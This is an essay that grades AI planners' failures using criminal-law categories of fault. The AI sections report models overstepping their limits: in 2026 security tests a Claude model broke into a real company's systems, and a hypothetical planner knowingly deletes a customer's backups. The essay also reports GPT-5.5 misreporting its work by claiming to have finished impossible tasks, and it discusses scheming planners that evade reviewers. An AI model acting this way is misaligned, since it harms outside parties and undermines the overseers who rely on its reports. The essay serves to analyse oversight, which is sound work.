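# Negligent, reckless, knowing or purposeful: grading the fault of AI planners with the categories of criminal law

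## What is an AI planner, and why grade its failures?

An AI planner is an AI system that takes a goal and works out how to reach it. For example, a programmer might ask one to speed up a slow database, and the planner would read the code and propose a few changes and the order in which to make them. Some planners only propose a plan, while others also carry it out. A reviewer, either a person or a second AI system, usually checks the work by approving the plan before it starts or by watching the individual steps.

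People who work on AI safety tend to treat a planner's failure as either a mistake or an attempt to work against its reviewer. Criminal law divides human failures more finely. Between accidents and harm that someone set out to cause, it has separate names for the person who should have noticed a danger, the person who noticed it and went ahead anyway, and the person who knew what would happen but was after something else. These distinctions have started to look relevant to AI. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests, apparently to finish the tests.

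### Proposing, checking and acting

Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes a tidy version of the arrangement. Some models generate competing plans, others criticize the plans and help choose among them, and still others carry out the chosen plan in small steps under a budget and a schedule. Each plan exists as text outside any one model, so a badly explained plan can be rejected. Drexler adds that a model of any ability could fill any of these roles. The planner may therefore be far more capable than its reviewer.

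The typical planner today is a language-model agent, a program that gives a text-generating model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, shows it the results and repeats until the task ends. Before a command, the model usually writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought. This is the closest thing a reviewer has to a record of why the model chose that command, though Anthropic warns that models do not always write down all of their reasoning. Because the agent plans and acts in the same loop, the reviewer may see one plan at the start and then a long series of small requests, or nothing at all until the end.

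People are not good at reviewing long streams of small requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single step. Part of that gap doesn't come from careless review, since most single steps are harmless and a user may reject a plan merely because it is clumsy. But the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

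Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a throwaway environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a live database. The true rate for careful users on their own systems is probably higher than 13.6%. These reasons don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

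Those testers could have seen the danger if they had looked. It is worse when the reviewer looks and still cannot see a plan's danger, because the planner knows more. The planner may have read thousands of files that the reviewer never opened. The reviewer gets its conclusions and whatever supporting facts it included, and cannot easily notice an omission.

In the usual set-up, which researchers call consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a less capable judge questions it and then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments that compared consultancy with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides. Judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Asking more questions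 only partly helps, because the consultant's answers also influence what the judge thinks to ask next.

Scalable oversight methods aim to help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. They have made progress in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

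When a plan is too hard to check, a reviewer has to judge the planner instead. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Carlsmith doubts that any amount of AI help would let ordinary crowd workers judge a new result in string theory. They would have to rely on what they knew about whoever did the work, such as past behavior on problems they could check, and on some reason to think that the good behavior carries over. To judge a planner in this way, it helps to know what kinds of planner there are.

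### Mistakes and adversaries

People commonly divide AI planners into two kinds, those that only make mistakes and those that work against their reviewers. We call this the honest–adversarial split. Carlsmith's essay deals first with AIs that have problems but are not actively adversarial toward people, and then with "scheming" AIs, which might sabotage their work or deliberately hold back good work. Carlsmith argues that reviewers need higher standards against schemers, because the review has to survive a wider range of threats.

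Engineers made the same distinction long before language models existed. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham contrast programming "Murphy's" computer, where whatever can go wrong eventually will, with writing security protocols for a network that an enemy controls, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The second job is much harder than it looks. In 1978 Needham helped design a three-message protocol for two parties to identify each other. It had a flaw that let an eavesdropper relay the messages and pose as one of the parties, and nobody found it for seventeen years. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security expert Schneier contrasts random faults with an intelligent opponent who wants things to fail as badly as possible, again and again.

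Some arithmetic shows why the distinction matters when designing a review process. Suppose that 2% of a planner's plans contain a dangerous flaw and that the reviewer catches 90% of flaws. If the flaws don't depend on what the reviewer is likely to miss, then 0.2% of plans, or one in 500, are dangerous and get through. A second, equally good reviewer with unrelated blind spots reduces that to one in 5,000. In general, with flaw rate p, catch rate c and k independent reviewers, the share of plans that are dangerous and get through is p(1 − c)^k. One can measure c by planting known flaws in a sample of plans and counting how many the reviewer finds.

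None of this works against an adversary. The 90% catch rate was an average over all the places where a flaw might fall, and an adversary familiar with the reviewer will put its flaw among the 10% that the reviewer misses. The chance of catching that flaw is close to zero, whatever the average was. A second reviewer helps only if the planner cannot find a spot that both reviewers overlook.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) calculated how often oversight would succeed in the adversarial case, where trusted models supervise a stronger, untrusted one, step by step through models of intermediate strength. The gap was 400 points on the Elo scale, which in chess means the stronger player expects to score about ten points out of eleven. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden traitors), 10.0% in a game about backdoors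 in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates dropped further as the gap widened. These are stylized games, and I would not apply the exact percentages to the review of real plans, but they help explain why people want to know early on whether they face an opponent.

The split between honest and hostile planners assumes that an honest planner's mistakes don't depend on what its reviewers can catch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. A planner with no hostile aim can therefore still accumulate mistakes that its reviewers are unlikely to catch.

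### A planner that fits neither side

Suppose a company asks a planner to free up disk space before a software release at midnight. The planner finds a large folder that nobody on the team seems to own, and it writes in its chain of thought that the folder may hold a customer's backups. It could find out in a minute by looking at the access log. But the release needs the space, so the planner deletes the folder without checking, and the customer loses the backups.

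Calling this an honest mistake seems wrong, because the planner held no false belief that better information would have corrected. ("Noticed" can mean only that the risk appears in the planner's own reasoning before the act.) Calling it adversarial also seems wrong, because the planner hid nothing from its reviewer and had no aim beyond the task. A reviewer who treated the case as a mistake would supply more facts, and one who treated it as adversarial would look for a secret goal. Neither response would do much to prevent a similar failure with the next folder.

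Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Two are familiar: the agent makes an honest mistake about how far the damage will reach, or it is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. The third is that an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. The fourth is "overeager" behavior, where the agent understands what the user wants and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic notes that such behavior can be tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to spot.

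The two-way split also puts some dishonest agents on the honest side. Bowkis and colleagues count an agent as scheming only if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, so isolated lies do not make it a schemer. Yet they report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

Criminal law has long had names for the cases in between. Its four grades of fault, in rising order of seriousness, are negligence, recklessness, knowledge and purpose. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that AI researchers pay too much attention to the number of mistakes a model makes and too little to their type, and retells the English civil case of Vaughan v. Menlove (1837). A man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbor warned him repeatedly that it was a fire hazard, and he replied that he would chance it. The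 case depended on whether he had taken the care that a prudent person would take. A modern criminal lawyer would be more interested in his reply, since it suggests that he had seen the risk. The planner with the disk-space problem wrote something similar.

People already apply the legal terms loosely to AI. In its assessment of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic attributes "recklessness" to its models, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. This is close to the legal definition but omits its central condition, that the actor was aware of the risk. A model could therefore be reckless in Anthropic's sense but only negligent in the legal sense. The legal terms can be applied to planners only if conditions like awareness can be given a definite meaning for a machine, and if someone could tell from the evidence whether a planner met them.

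### Blame and prediction

A grade of fault can serve two purposes. One is to assign blame, as a court does when it uses the grade to help settle what the defendant did wrong and how severe the punishment should be. This use concerns past conduct and assumes that the defendant can deserve punishment, which is a large assumption to make about a language model.

Grading fault also helps with prediction. Suppose a driver scrapes a parked bicycle. If he never saw it, a reflector would have saved the bicycle. If he saw it and tried to squeeze past because he was late, a reflector would have made no difference, though a later appointment might have. If he was aiming at it, he will probably try again. Each grade comes with a guess about which changes in the facts would have changed the conduct, and that guess is useful to the bicycle's owner whether or not anybody blames the driver.

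The guess is hard to test with human beings, because nobody can rerun the event. Researchers can come close with a language model by taking the record of an episode, changing one detail and letting the model continue from there. Anthropic did this with one of its 2026 incidents. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the participant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a planted secret. A configuration error had left the exercise connected to the internet, and the model came upon a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real, assumed that the exercise covered it, and attacked it.

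In unaltered reruns, the model acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old left the figure at about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Evidence about permission therefore affected the model's behavior far more than evidence that the target was real. These reruns are limited because they start partway through an episode and the added text never matches a real environment perfectly. Still, they give a reviewer reason to spell out what is off limits to this model rather than count on signs that the target is real to stop it.

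The two jobs also require different levels of certainty. A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt before it convicts, but a reviewer deciding whether to let a planner work with a hospital's records can reasonably refuse if they think there is a one-in-five chance that it tends to notice risks and carry on anyway.

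## How does criminal law grade fault between accident and intent?

The names of the four grades come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, published the Code in 1962 as a draft for state legislatures to copy. The Code has no legal force of its own, but many states enacted this section, and New Hampshire's *General Requirements of Culpability* follows it closely. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), these definitions of fault have influenced American criminal law more than anything else in the Code.

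Before 1962, American courts used terms such as "general intent", "specific intent" and "malice aforethought". The law professor Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, calls them confusing and says lawyers could manipulate them endlessly. The drafters of the Model Penal Code replaced them with four terms and gave each a test.

One example can illustrate all four categories. A contractor knocks down an old warehouse with an excavator, and the collapse kills a man asleep on the second floor. Only what the contractor believes and wants will change from one category to the next.

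### From accident to purpose

A guard searched the warehouse at seven in the morning, locked it and told the contractor that it was empty. The man got in afterwards. The contractor believes, with good reason, that nobody is inside, so his killing of the man is an accident. The Code has no special term for accidents. A person who acted with none of the four kinds of fault is not guilty of a crime, although a state may still fine people for minor violations without proving fault.

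Suppose that at eight o'clock the contractor walked through the ground floor and passed a camping stove that was still warm. He thought nothing of it and still believes the building is empty. This is **negligence**, because he should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and wasn't. His belief is as sincere as it was in the accident, but this time he had seen something that would have alerted a reasonable person. Negligence is therefore an odd mental state, since it consists of a lack of awareness.

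To convict the contractor of a crime of negligence under the Code, a jury has to find that his failure to notice was a "gross deviation" from the care that a reasonable person would take, given the purpose of the work and what he knew. A civil case can require less. The owner of the haystack in Vaughan v. Menlove lost his because he had fallen short of ordinary prudence.

In the next version he sees the stove and understands what it means. He thinks there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that somebody is upstairs. But the excavator has to go back to the hire firm at noon, so he starts. This is **recklessness**, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It adds awareness to negligence, and the risk may be exactly the same size. The "gross deviation" standard applies again, but now to the decision to go ahead. (The comparison here is with a "law-abiding" person instead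 of a "reasonable" one, a change of wording that doesn't seem to alter the meaning.)

The drafters put no number on "substantial", and "unjustifiable" often matters more. A surgeon may operate believing that the patient has a one-in-five chance of dying during surgery. That is twice the contractor's risk, but the patient will die without the operation. If the warehouse had been about to topple onto a crowded market, knocking it down at once might also have been justified, despite the same one-in-ten chance that someone was inside.

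Next, the contractor sees the man at a second-floor window. He would much prefer the man to be somewhere else, but he doesn't want to lose the day, so he starts the excavator. He now acts with **knowledge**. Under the Code, a person knowingly causes a result, such as a death, if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow. He knows an existing fact, such as someone's presence in the building, if he is aware of it. Being aware of a high probability that the fact exists is also enough, unless he actually believes it doesn't exist. Arguments about willful blindness start from that rule.

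Neither test for knowledge involves a "gross deviation" or any weighing of risks against reasons. A person who knowingly causes serious harm can still have a justification, but only within narrow limits. Simons points out in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that the justifications under the Code are mainly self-defense and the choice of a lesser evil.

Finally, suppose that the man upstairs is due to testify against the contractor, and the contractor knocks the building down to kill him. The contractor acts with **purpose** because the death is his "conscious object", whether he wants it for its own sake or as a means to staying out of prison. One way to tell purpose from knowledge is to imagine the man crawling out of the rubble unhurt. A contractor who merely knew the man would die would be relieved, but this one would have failed to silence the witness.

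Negligence, recklessness and knowledge differ in what the contractor notices or how sure he is. Purpose depends on what he wants, and it doesn't require him to be sure of anything. If he thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the witness was inside, and he demolished the warehouse in the hope of killing the witness, he would still have acted purposely.

### The rules for combining the grades

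A criminal statute usually sets a minimum grade of fault, and proof of a higher grade also satisfies it. A prosecutor who has to prove recklessness can therefore do so by proving knowledge or purpose. Otherwise, a defendant charged with reckless killing could be acquitted by proving that he meant to kill.

The same rule covers the contractor who only hopes that the witness is inside. He lacks the near-certainty that knowledge of a result requires, but his purpose substitutes for it. The drafters chose to rank purpose above knowledge. That ranking doesn't follow from the definitions, whereas anyone who is certain of a harm is by definition aware of the risk.

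When a statute doesn't specify a level of fault, the minimum is recklessness. A careless person who never noticed the danger is therefore guilty only if the legislature has specifically made negligence enough. A purpose can be conditional. A contractor who means to bring the wall down on a squatter only if the squatter refuses to leave still has a purpose to harm him.

These grades of fault apply separately to each element of an offense. The Code's elements include the actor's conduct, the circumstances around it and its result, so a person can have a different grade for each in a single episode.

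Suppose that a client hires the contractor to demolish number 14, but he misreads the work order and demolishes number 16. He has also seen the warm stove in number 16 and suspects that someone is upstairs. His conduct, knocking down a building, is purposeful. He is at most negligent about one of the circumstances, that the building's owner never agreed to the demolition, because this had not crossed his mind, although a second look at the order would have told him. He is reckless about the man's death. Calling the contractor "reckless" is therefore incomplete without saying what he was reckless about.

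The answer determines which crimes he has committed. Suppose a statute punishes anyone who "knowingly destroys a building belonging to another". Because the statute names one grade of fault without limiting it to particular elements, the grade applies to all of them. The contractor knew he was destroying a building but not that it was someone else's, so he is not guilty of this offense, though he could still be guilty of recklessly causing a death. Where an offense comes in degrees that depend on fault, a court goes by the lowest grade that the prosecution has proved for any material element. Simons regards the Code's shift from a guilty mind for the whole crime to a state of mind for each element as one of its main achievements.

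Grading fault this way also makes "honest mistake" a less useful description, because an honest mistake can be an accident or a serious fault, depending on how the person came to make it. Under the Code, a mistake is a defense only if it rules out the grade that the crime requires. The contractor's sincere belief that he was at number 14 rules out knowledge, but he may still have been negligent. The Code defines a "reasonable" belief as one that the person was neither reckless nor negligent in holding.

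### Where English and German courts draw the lines

Other legal systems give some of the same words different meanings. The English meaning of recklessness goes back to *Regina v. Cunningham* (1957). The defendant, short of money, tore a gas meter off its pipe in the basement of an empty house in Bradford to steal the coins, and left without turning off the gas. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham*, he got eight shillings. The gas seeped through the wall and partly asphyxiated Mrs. Wade, asleep next door. Prosecutors charged him with "maliciously" causing her to take a noxious thing.

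The trial judge told the jury that "malicious" meant wicked, and they convicted Cunningham. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury should have considered whether he foresaw that removing the meter might injure someone and removed it anyway. His obvious purpose to steal did not show whether he had thought of the gas.

In 1981 the House of Lords, then the highest English court, changed the test for recklessness in its Caldwell decision. A person who damaged property was now reckless if he had given no thought to an obvious risk. *The unresolved problem of recklessness* objects that this is in effect a definition of negligence, or so close to one that it serves no purpose.

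The Caldwell test lasted until *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a bin and left, assuming that the fire would go out by itself. It spread and caused more than £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions and overruled Caldwell. Since then, a defendant in England has been reckless only if he was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances as he knew them. In a later case, the High Court of Australia noted that the old test had made no allowance for a defendant's youth or limited mental capacity.

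The English test now requires awareness, as the Code does, but it doesn't require the risk to be "substantial" or the deviation to be "gross". A contractor who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone is inside, and who goes ahead to save ten minutes, could be reckless in England and perhaps not under the Code. Unlike the English test, South Australia's definition of recklessness for offenses that cause physical or mental harm includes the word "substantial", as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions* records.

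English judges have had even more trouble separating recklessness from intention. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find an intention to injure if the father had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Where a defendant did not want the harm, a jury may find that he intended it only if he foresaw it as virtually certain.

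So in England, the contractor who sees the man at the window and reluctantly carries on can be found to have intended to kill him. Under the Code, he acts knowingly but not purposely. The difference matters less for homicide, because American states typically treat both knowing and purposeful killings as murder. It matters more for crimes such as treason and attempt, where American law often requires purpose.

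The Lords took a long time to settle on virtual certainty. In a 1974 case about a woman who had burned down a rival's house and killed the rival's children, three of the five judges upheld the murder conviction, but each gave a different account of how likely the defendant had to think the harm was. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion in Woollin, admitted that under the stricter test a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team might be guilty only of manslaughter, because he may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Lord Steyn thought this tolerable because a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

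German courts grade fault in the middle of the scale by the person's attitude to the risk. Suppose two contractors each think there is a one-in-ten chance that someone is in the warehouse. One tells himself that if somebody is in there, it's too bad. The other tells himself that whoever lit the stove has surely left by now. Under the Model Penal Code both are reckless, provided that the second still sees a real risk. A German court would find that the first had *dolus eventualis*, a form of intention in which a person accepts that going ahead may cause the harm. It would find the second consciously negligent, because he saw the danger but trusted that nothing would happen. The German penal code normally sets a minimum of five years in prison for an intentional killing and a maximum of five for a negligent one.

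Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, describes *dolus eventualis* as a subcategory of recklessness that Germany and the Netherlands punish about as severely as purpose or knowledge. He calls "acceptance" a notoriously vague criterion. The two contractors did the same thing and estimated the risk to be the same, so a court has to work out what each was thinking.

### One scale or two?

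The German rule raises doubt about whether the Code's four grades form a single scale. Simons observes that only purpose, the highest grade, depends on desire, while the other three depend on what the actor believed or should have believed. If belief and desire are separate scales, the contractor has a position on each. The table shows how the Code would grade him for the man's death, assuming that the risk was unjustifiable and the deviation gross.

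| What the contractor wants | He should have noticed the risk but didn't | He thinks the chance is one in ten | He is practically certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's death | Cannot arise | Purpose | Purpose |
| Nothing either way; he doesn't care | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
| The man to be safe | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |

The last two rows are identical, so indifference to the man's life does not change the grade. Simons thinks it often should. One of his examples is a torturer who beats a victim for pleasure and wants to keep the victim alive so that the pleasure lasts, but the victim dies. The torturer had no purpose to kill and was not practically certain of the death, so by the four grades alone the killing is only reckless. Few people would consider him less culpable than a man who kills in a single deliberate act. American courts put such cases in a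 special category of murder, called "depraved heart" or "extreme indifference" murder.

Simons also argues that more awareness doesn't always mean more fault. One manufacturer might study the safety of a design carefully and wrongly conclude that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks. Another, in a hurry to sell, might not look into the risks at all. The second is more to blame, even though it knew less.

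Someone who does a thing often enough can be nearly certain of a bad result without being at fault. A person who plans to drive 700,000 miles over a lifetime can predict at least one faultless accident that damages somebody's property, but it would be absurd to convict that driver of knowingly destroying property. Simons adds that Wal-Mart is big enough to be sure that thousands of its workers are undocumented, however carefully it screens them. Without some further condition, such as a serious risk concentrated on a particular person, the definition of knowledge covers a great deal of ordinary conduct.

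The law professors Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan go the other way and try to merge everything into one kind of fault. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009), in *Crime and Culpability*, argue that only two things determine how culpable people are: the risks to others that they believe they are imposing, and their reasons for imposing them. Roughly, an act is culpable when

Σ pᵢhᵢ > Σ qⱼbⱼ

where pᵢ is the actor's own credence that a harm of size hᵢ will follow, and qⱼ is the actor's credence that the act will bring about a benefit of size bⱼ. The contractor who wants to return the excavator by noon sets a one-in-ten chance of a death against a day's hire, and is clearly culpable. Suppose instead that the warehouse is about to fall, and that he thinks knocking it down now has an even chance of saving ten people in the market. He expects to cost a tenth of a life and to save five. His belief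 about the man upstairs is the same, but on this account he has done nothing wrong.

On this view, an actor has knowledge when the probability of harm is close to one, and purpose when their reason for acting is about as bad as a reason can be. The view drops the separate requirement that the risk be "substantial". *The Essence of Culpability* argues that this requirement was never independent of whether the risk was justified. Simons largely agrees on this point, since even a tiny risk may be inexcusable if someone takes it for a bad enough reason. Alexander and colleagues also hold that outcomes don't affect culpability, so a reckless contractor who happens to flatten an empty building is as culpable as one who kills.

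Simons doubts that the formula fully accounts for culpability. Suppose two people want to kill the same victim. One fires at point-blank range and expects to succeed. The other fires from across the room to make the killing more exciting, and thinks the shot has a 30 percent chance of success. The first shooter perceives about three times as much risk to the victim, but it is hard to see the second as much less culpable.

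Or suppose someone is driving passengers to a hospital. The driver might knowingly kill one pedestrian to save five passengers, or take a 20 percent risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. The ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is five to one in both cases. Many people would accept only the second, which suggests that knowingly killing someone differs in kind from risking their death.

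To keep juries consistent, Alexander and colleagues propose that legislatures assign weights to different interests and reasons and that judges use a sentencing matrix. Simons also predicts that the simplification would not last, because these measures would soon bring back something like the old list of crimes.

No one in this dispute treats the Code's ranking as a reliable measure of blame in every case. Antill argues in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture* that a person who acts purposely can be less culpable than one who is reckless or even negligent. Someone who ends a dying spouse's life at the spouse's request acts purposely, but many people would judge that person less harshly than a driver who speeds past a school for fun. The ranking is a better guide to blame when the other facts are the same, as they are in the warehouse.

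### Is negligence a fault at all?

Alexander and Ferzan's formula has no place for negligence, because a person who has not noticed a risk has no credence to put into the formula. They accept this and hold that negligence is not culpable. Their hardest case is an example of their own, in which a couple put their small child in a bath and leave the water running while they go down to greet dinner guests who could help their careers. The couple know the child will be in danger if they don't come back, and they correctly believe they have plenty of time. Then they get caught up in impressing the guests and forget, with tragic results.

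Alexander and colleagues say that the couple took no great risk when they went downstairs and that, once they had forgotten the child, they could not make themselves remember. Punishing them would mean punishing them for something they could not control at the time.

They also argue that nobody can define the "reasonable person" who is supposed to have noticed the danger. If this person knows all the facts, every accident is negligent, and if this person believes only what the defendant believed, nobody is ever negligent. Simons replies that a good definition lies between these extremes, where the reasonable person starts with the defendant's actual beliefs and has the powers of attention, inference and self-control that a community can fairly expect. On this definition, a reasonable contractor has also seen the warm stove and works out what it means.

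Simons then uses the argument about control to challenge the idea of awareness itself. People who take risks seldom have an exact danger in mind. Alexander and colleagues therefore count a driver as reckless if she runs a red light with only a vague sense that it is dangerous, as long as she could have said why after a second's thought. But a driver who looks down to change a CD could also have named the danger after a second's thought, and that driver looks merely negligent. If both are aware enough to be culpable, the distinction between noticing a risk and failing to notice it largely disappears.

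In 1961, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote the best-known defense of punishing negligence. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, quotes his example of an argument over a broken vase. One person pleads that he just didn't think, and the other answers that he should have. Hart considered this answer fair in ordinary circumstances. In his view, punishment is justified because the person had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires and a fair opportunity to use them. Those capacities include thinking before acting and telling dangerous situations from safe ones.

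Sometimes the evidence shows that a person could not have helped failing to think, for example because his memory was defective or because repeated instruction had made no difference. Without such evidence, Hart saw no reason to doubt "he could have thought about it" more than "he could have done otherwise", which people readily say of deliberate wrongdoing. He did not conclude that legislatures should make negligence a crime.

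Finkelstein, in *Responsibility for Unintended Consequences*, reports that the prevailing view since Hart has favored criminal liability for negligence, and then argues against that view. Greenberg takes another objection from the legal theorist Andrew Simester, that having a capacity and failing to use it doesn't always reflect badly on someone. If a second couple forgot the bath because they had just learned by phone of a death in the family, most people would judge them differently from the couple with the dinner guests, though both couples had the same capacity to remember. Greenberg therefore adds a second condition to Hart's, that the lapse must also show ill will or too little concern for others. This condition is about attitude, much like the one Simons finds missing higher up the scale.

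Someone can agree with Alexander and Ferzan about punishment without fully excusing the first couple. *Negligence and Culpability*, an essay replying to them, argues that a person can be blameworthy for negligent conduct without deserving to suffer for it. The couple might then have to answer to their family for what happened, even if no court should imprison them.

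## When does avoiding the truth count as knowing it?

The contractor with the excavator could also make sure he never finds out. Suppose he has seen the warm stove and thinks somebody is probably upstairs. The guard offers to run up and check, which would take two minutes. The contractor tells him not to, because he would rather not know. If the man dies, the contractor can truthfully say he never knew anyone was there.

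Lawyers call deliberately avoiding the truth willful blindness or willful ignorance. A classic English example is an innkeeper who believes there is gambling in his back room and arranges never to go in. Many crimes require knowledge, and if deliberate ignorance were a defense, people could protect themselves by refusing to look. American courts therefore let willful blindness satisfy a knowledge requirement, though they have had trouble agreeing on how to define it.

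### A driver, a landlord and a copied fryer

In the leading case, a stranger who gave his name only as Ray offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell and his friend in a Tijuana bar. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car back to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat.

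According to a federal agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car. He had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, and when he found nothing he assumed the border officers wouldn't either. At trial he admitted that he had seen a "void" in the trunk and had not investigated it.

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a drug conviction by nine votes to four. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are not absolutely certain of. It also worried that many drug couriers could truthfully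 testify that they had no positive knowledge of their load.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented. He argued that the instruction should have required Jewell to be aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. He imagined a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may be determined not to learn what is inside before he gets home, yet he is entirely innocent. Kennedy also objected that the instruction didn't tell the jury to acquit Jewell if he actually believed the car held no drugs, and that it allowed a conviction for ignorance under a statute that required knowledge. The majority conceded that the trial judge should have covered the first two points, but the defense had not objected on those grounds.

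The so-called ostrich instruction, which lets a jury infer knowledge from deliberate avoidance of the truth, may lead it to convict somebody who was only incurious. This was the concern in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990). Nicholas Janis, a gambler, rented out a house in a Chicago suburb at the request of a bookmaker he knew, who said it was for a recently divorced friend. The bookmaker's organization used the house to take bets by telephone. Janis got 60 days in jail for his part in the gambling business, and his guilt depended on whether he knew what the house was for. The judge had told the jury it could infer that he knew if he had a strong suspicion and "shut his eyes for fear that he would learn".

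The government pointed out that Janis had never gone to look at the house, though it was just off the road he took to work. Judge Posner replied that this showed only a lack of curiosity, which is carelessness rather than avoidance. It would have been avoidance if the house had stood on Janis's route and he had changed his route for fear of what he might see. The court thought there was plenty of evidence that Janis had known all along, but it still ordered a new trial. The jury should have had to decide whether he knew, and the trial judge's instruction had invited it to consider avoidance when there had been none.

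Posner did allow that avoidance can be purely mental, "a cutting off of one's normal curiosity by an effort of will". This makes the requirement much harder to apply, because an effort of will, unlike a changed route, usually leaves no evidence.

The Supreme Court settled on a test in a civil case about deep fryers. SEB had a US patent on a fryer that stayed cool to the touch. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, agreed to supply fryers to Sunbeam, an American company. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer made for a foreign market, which carried no US patent markings, and copied all but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. He did not find SEB's patent and reported no infringement.

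SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe SEB's patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this claim requires knowledge of the infringement and, by eight votes to one, that willful blindness is enough. A defendant is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. That standard was too loose, because a known risk can fall well short of a high probability and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid the truth.

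Pentalpha lost anyway. Its president held many US patents and knew that products for foreign markets usually lack US patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

### Where the tests disagree

Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, the drafters' answer to willful blindness, treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it doesn't. But the rule doesn't require the person to have avoided finding out.

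The legal theorist Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, describes a man carrying a suitcase who thinks there is a 60% chance that it contains drugs. He has no feasible way to check, and he makes no effort to stay ignorant. If 60% counts as a high probability, he knows about the drugs under the Code. Under the *Global-Tech* test he is only reckless, because he hasn't avoided anything and so isn't willfully blind. At 90% the probability is clearly high, and the two tests still give different results. Sarch thinks the Code gets this case wrong, since the man has only taken a risk.

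The two tests can also give different results for someone who avoids the truth but sincerely believes that nothing is wrong. Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court and the only dissenter in *Global-Tech* (2011), argued that a person can see a high probability that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. The Code protects such a person, but the Supreme Court's two requirements, read literally, do not. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, combines the two approaches. It requires both a high probability and deliberate avoidance, and it rules out knowledge if the defendant actually believed the contrary or was simply careless.

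The table applies the three rules to a courier whose suitcase does contain drugs, and shows whether each one treats him as knowing it.

| What the courier thinks and does | *Model Penal Code* | Supreme Court | Ninth Circuit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks drugs are 90% likely and has no way to check | Yes | No | No |
| Thinks drugs are 90% likely and refuses an easy check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
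| Thinks drugs are 35% likely and refuses an easy check | No | No | No |
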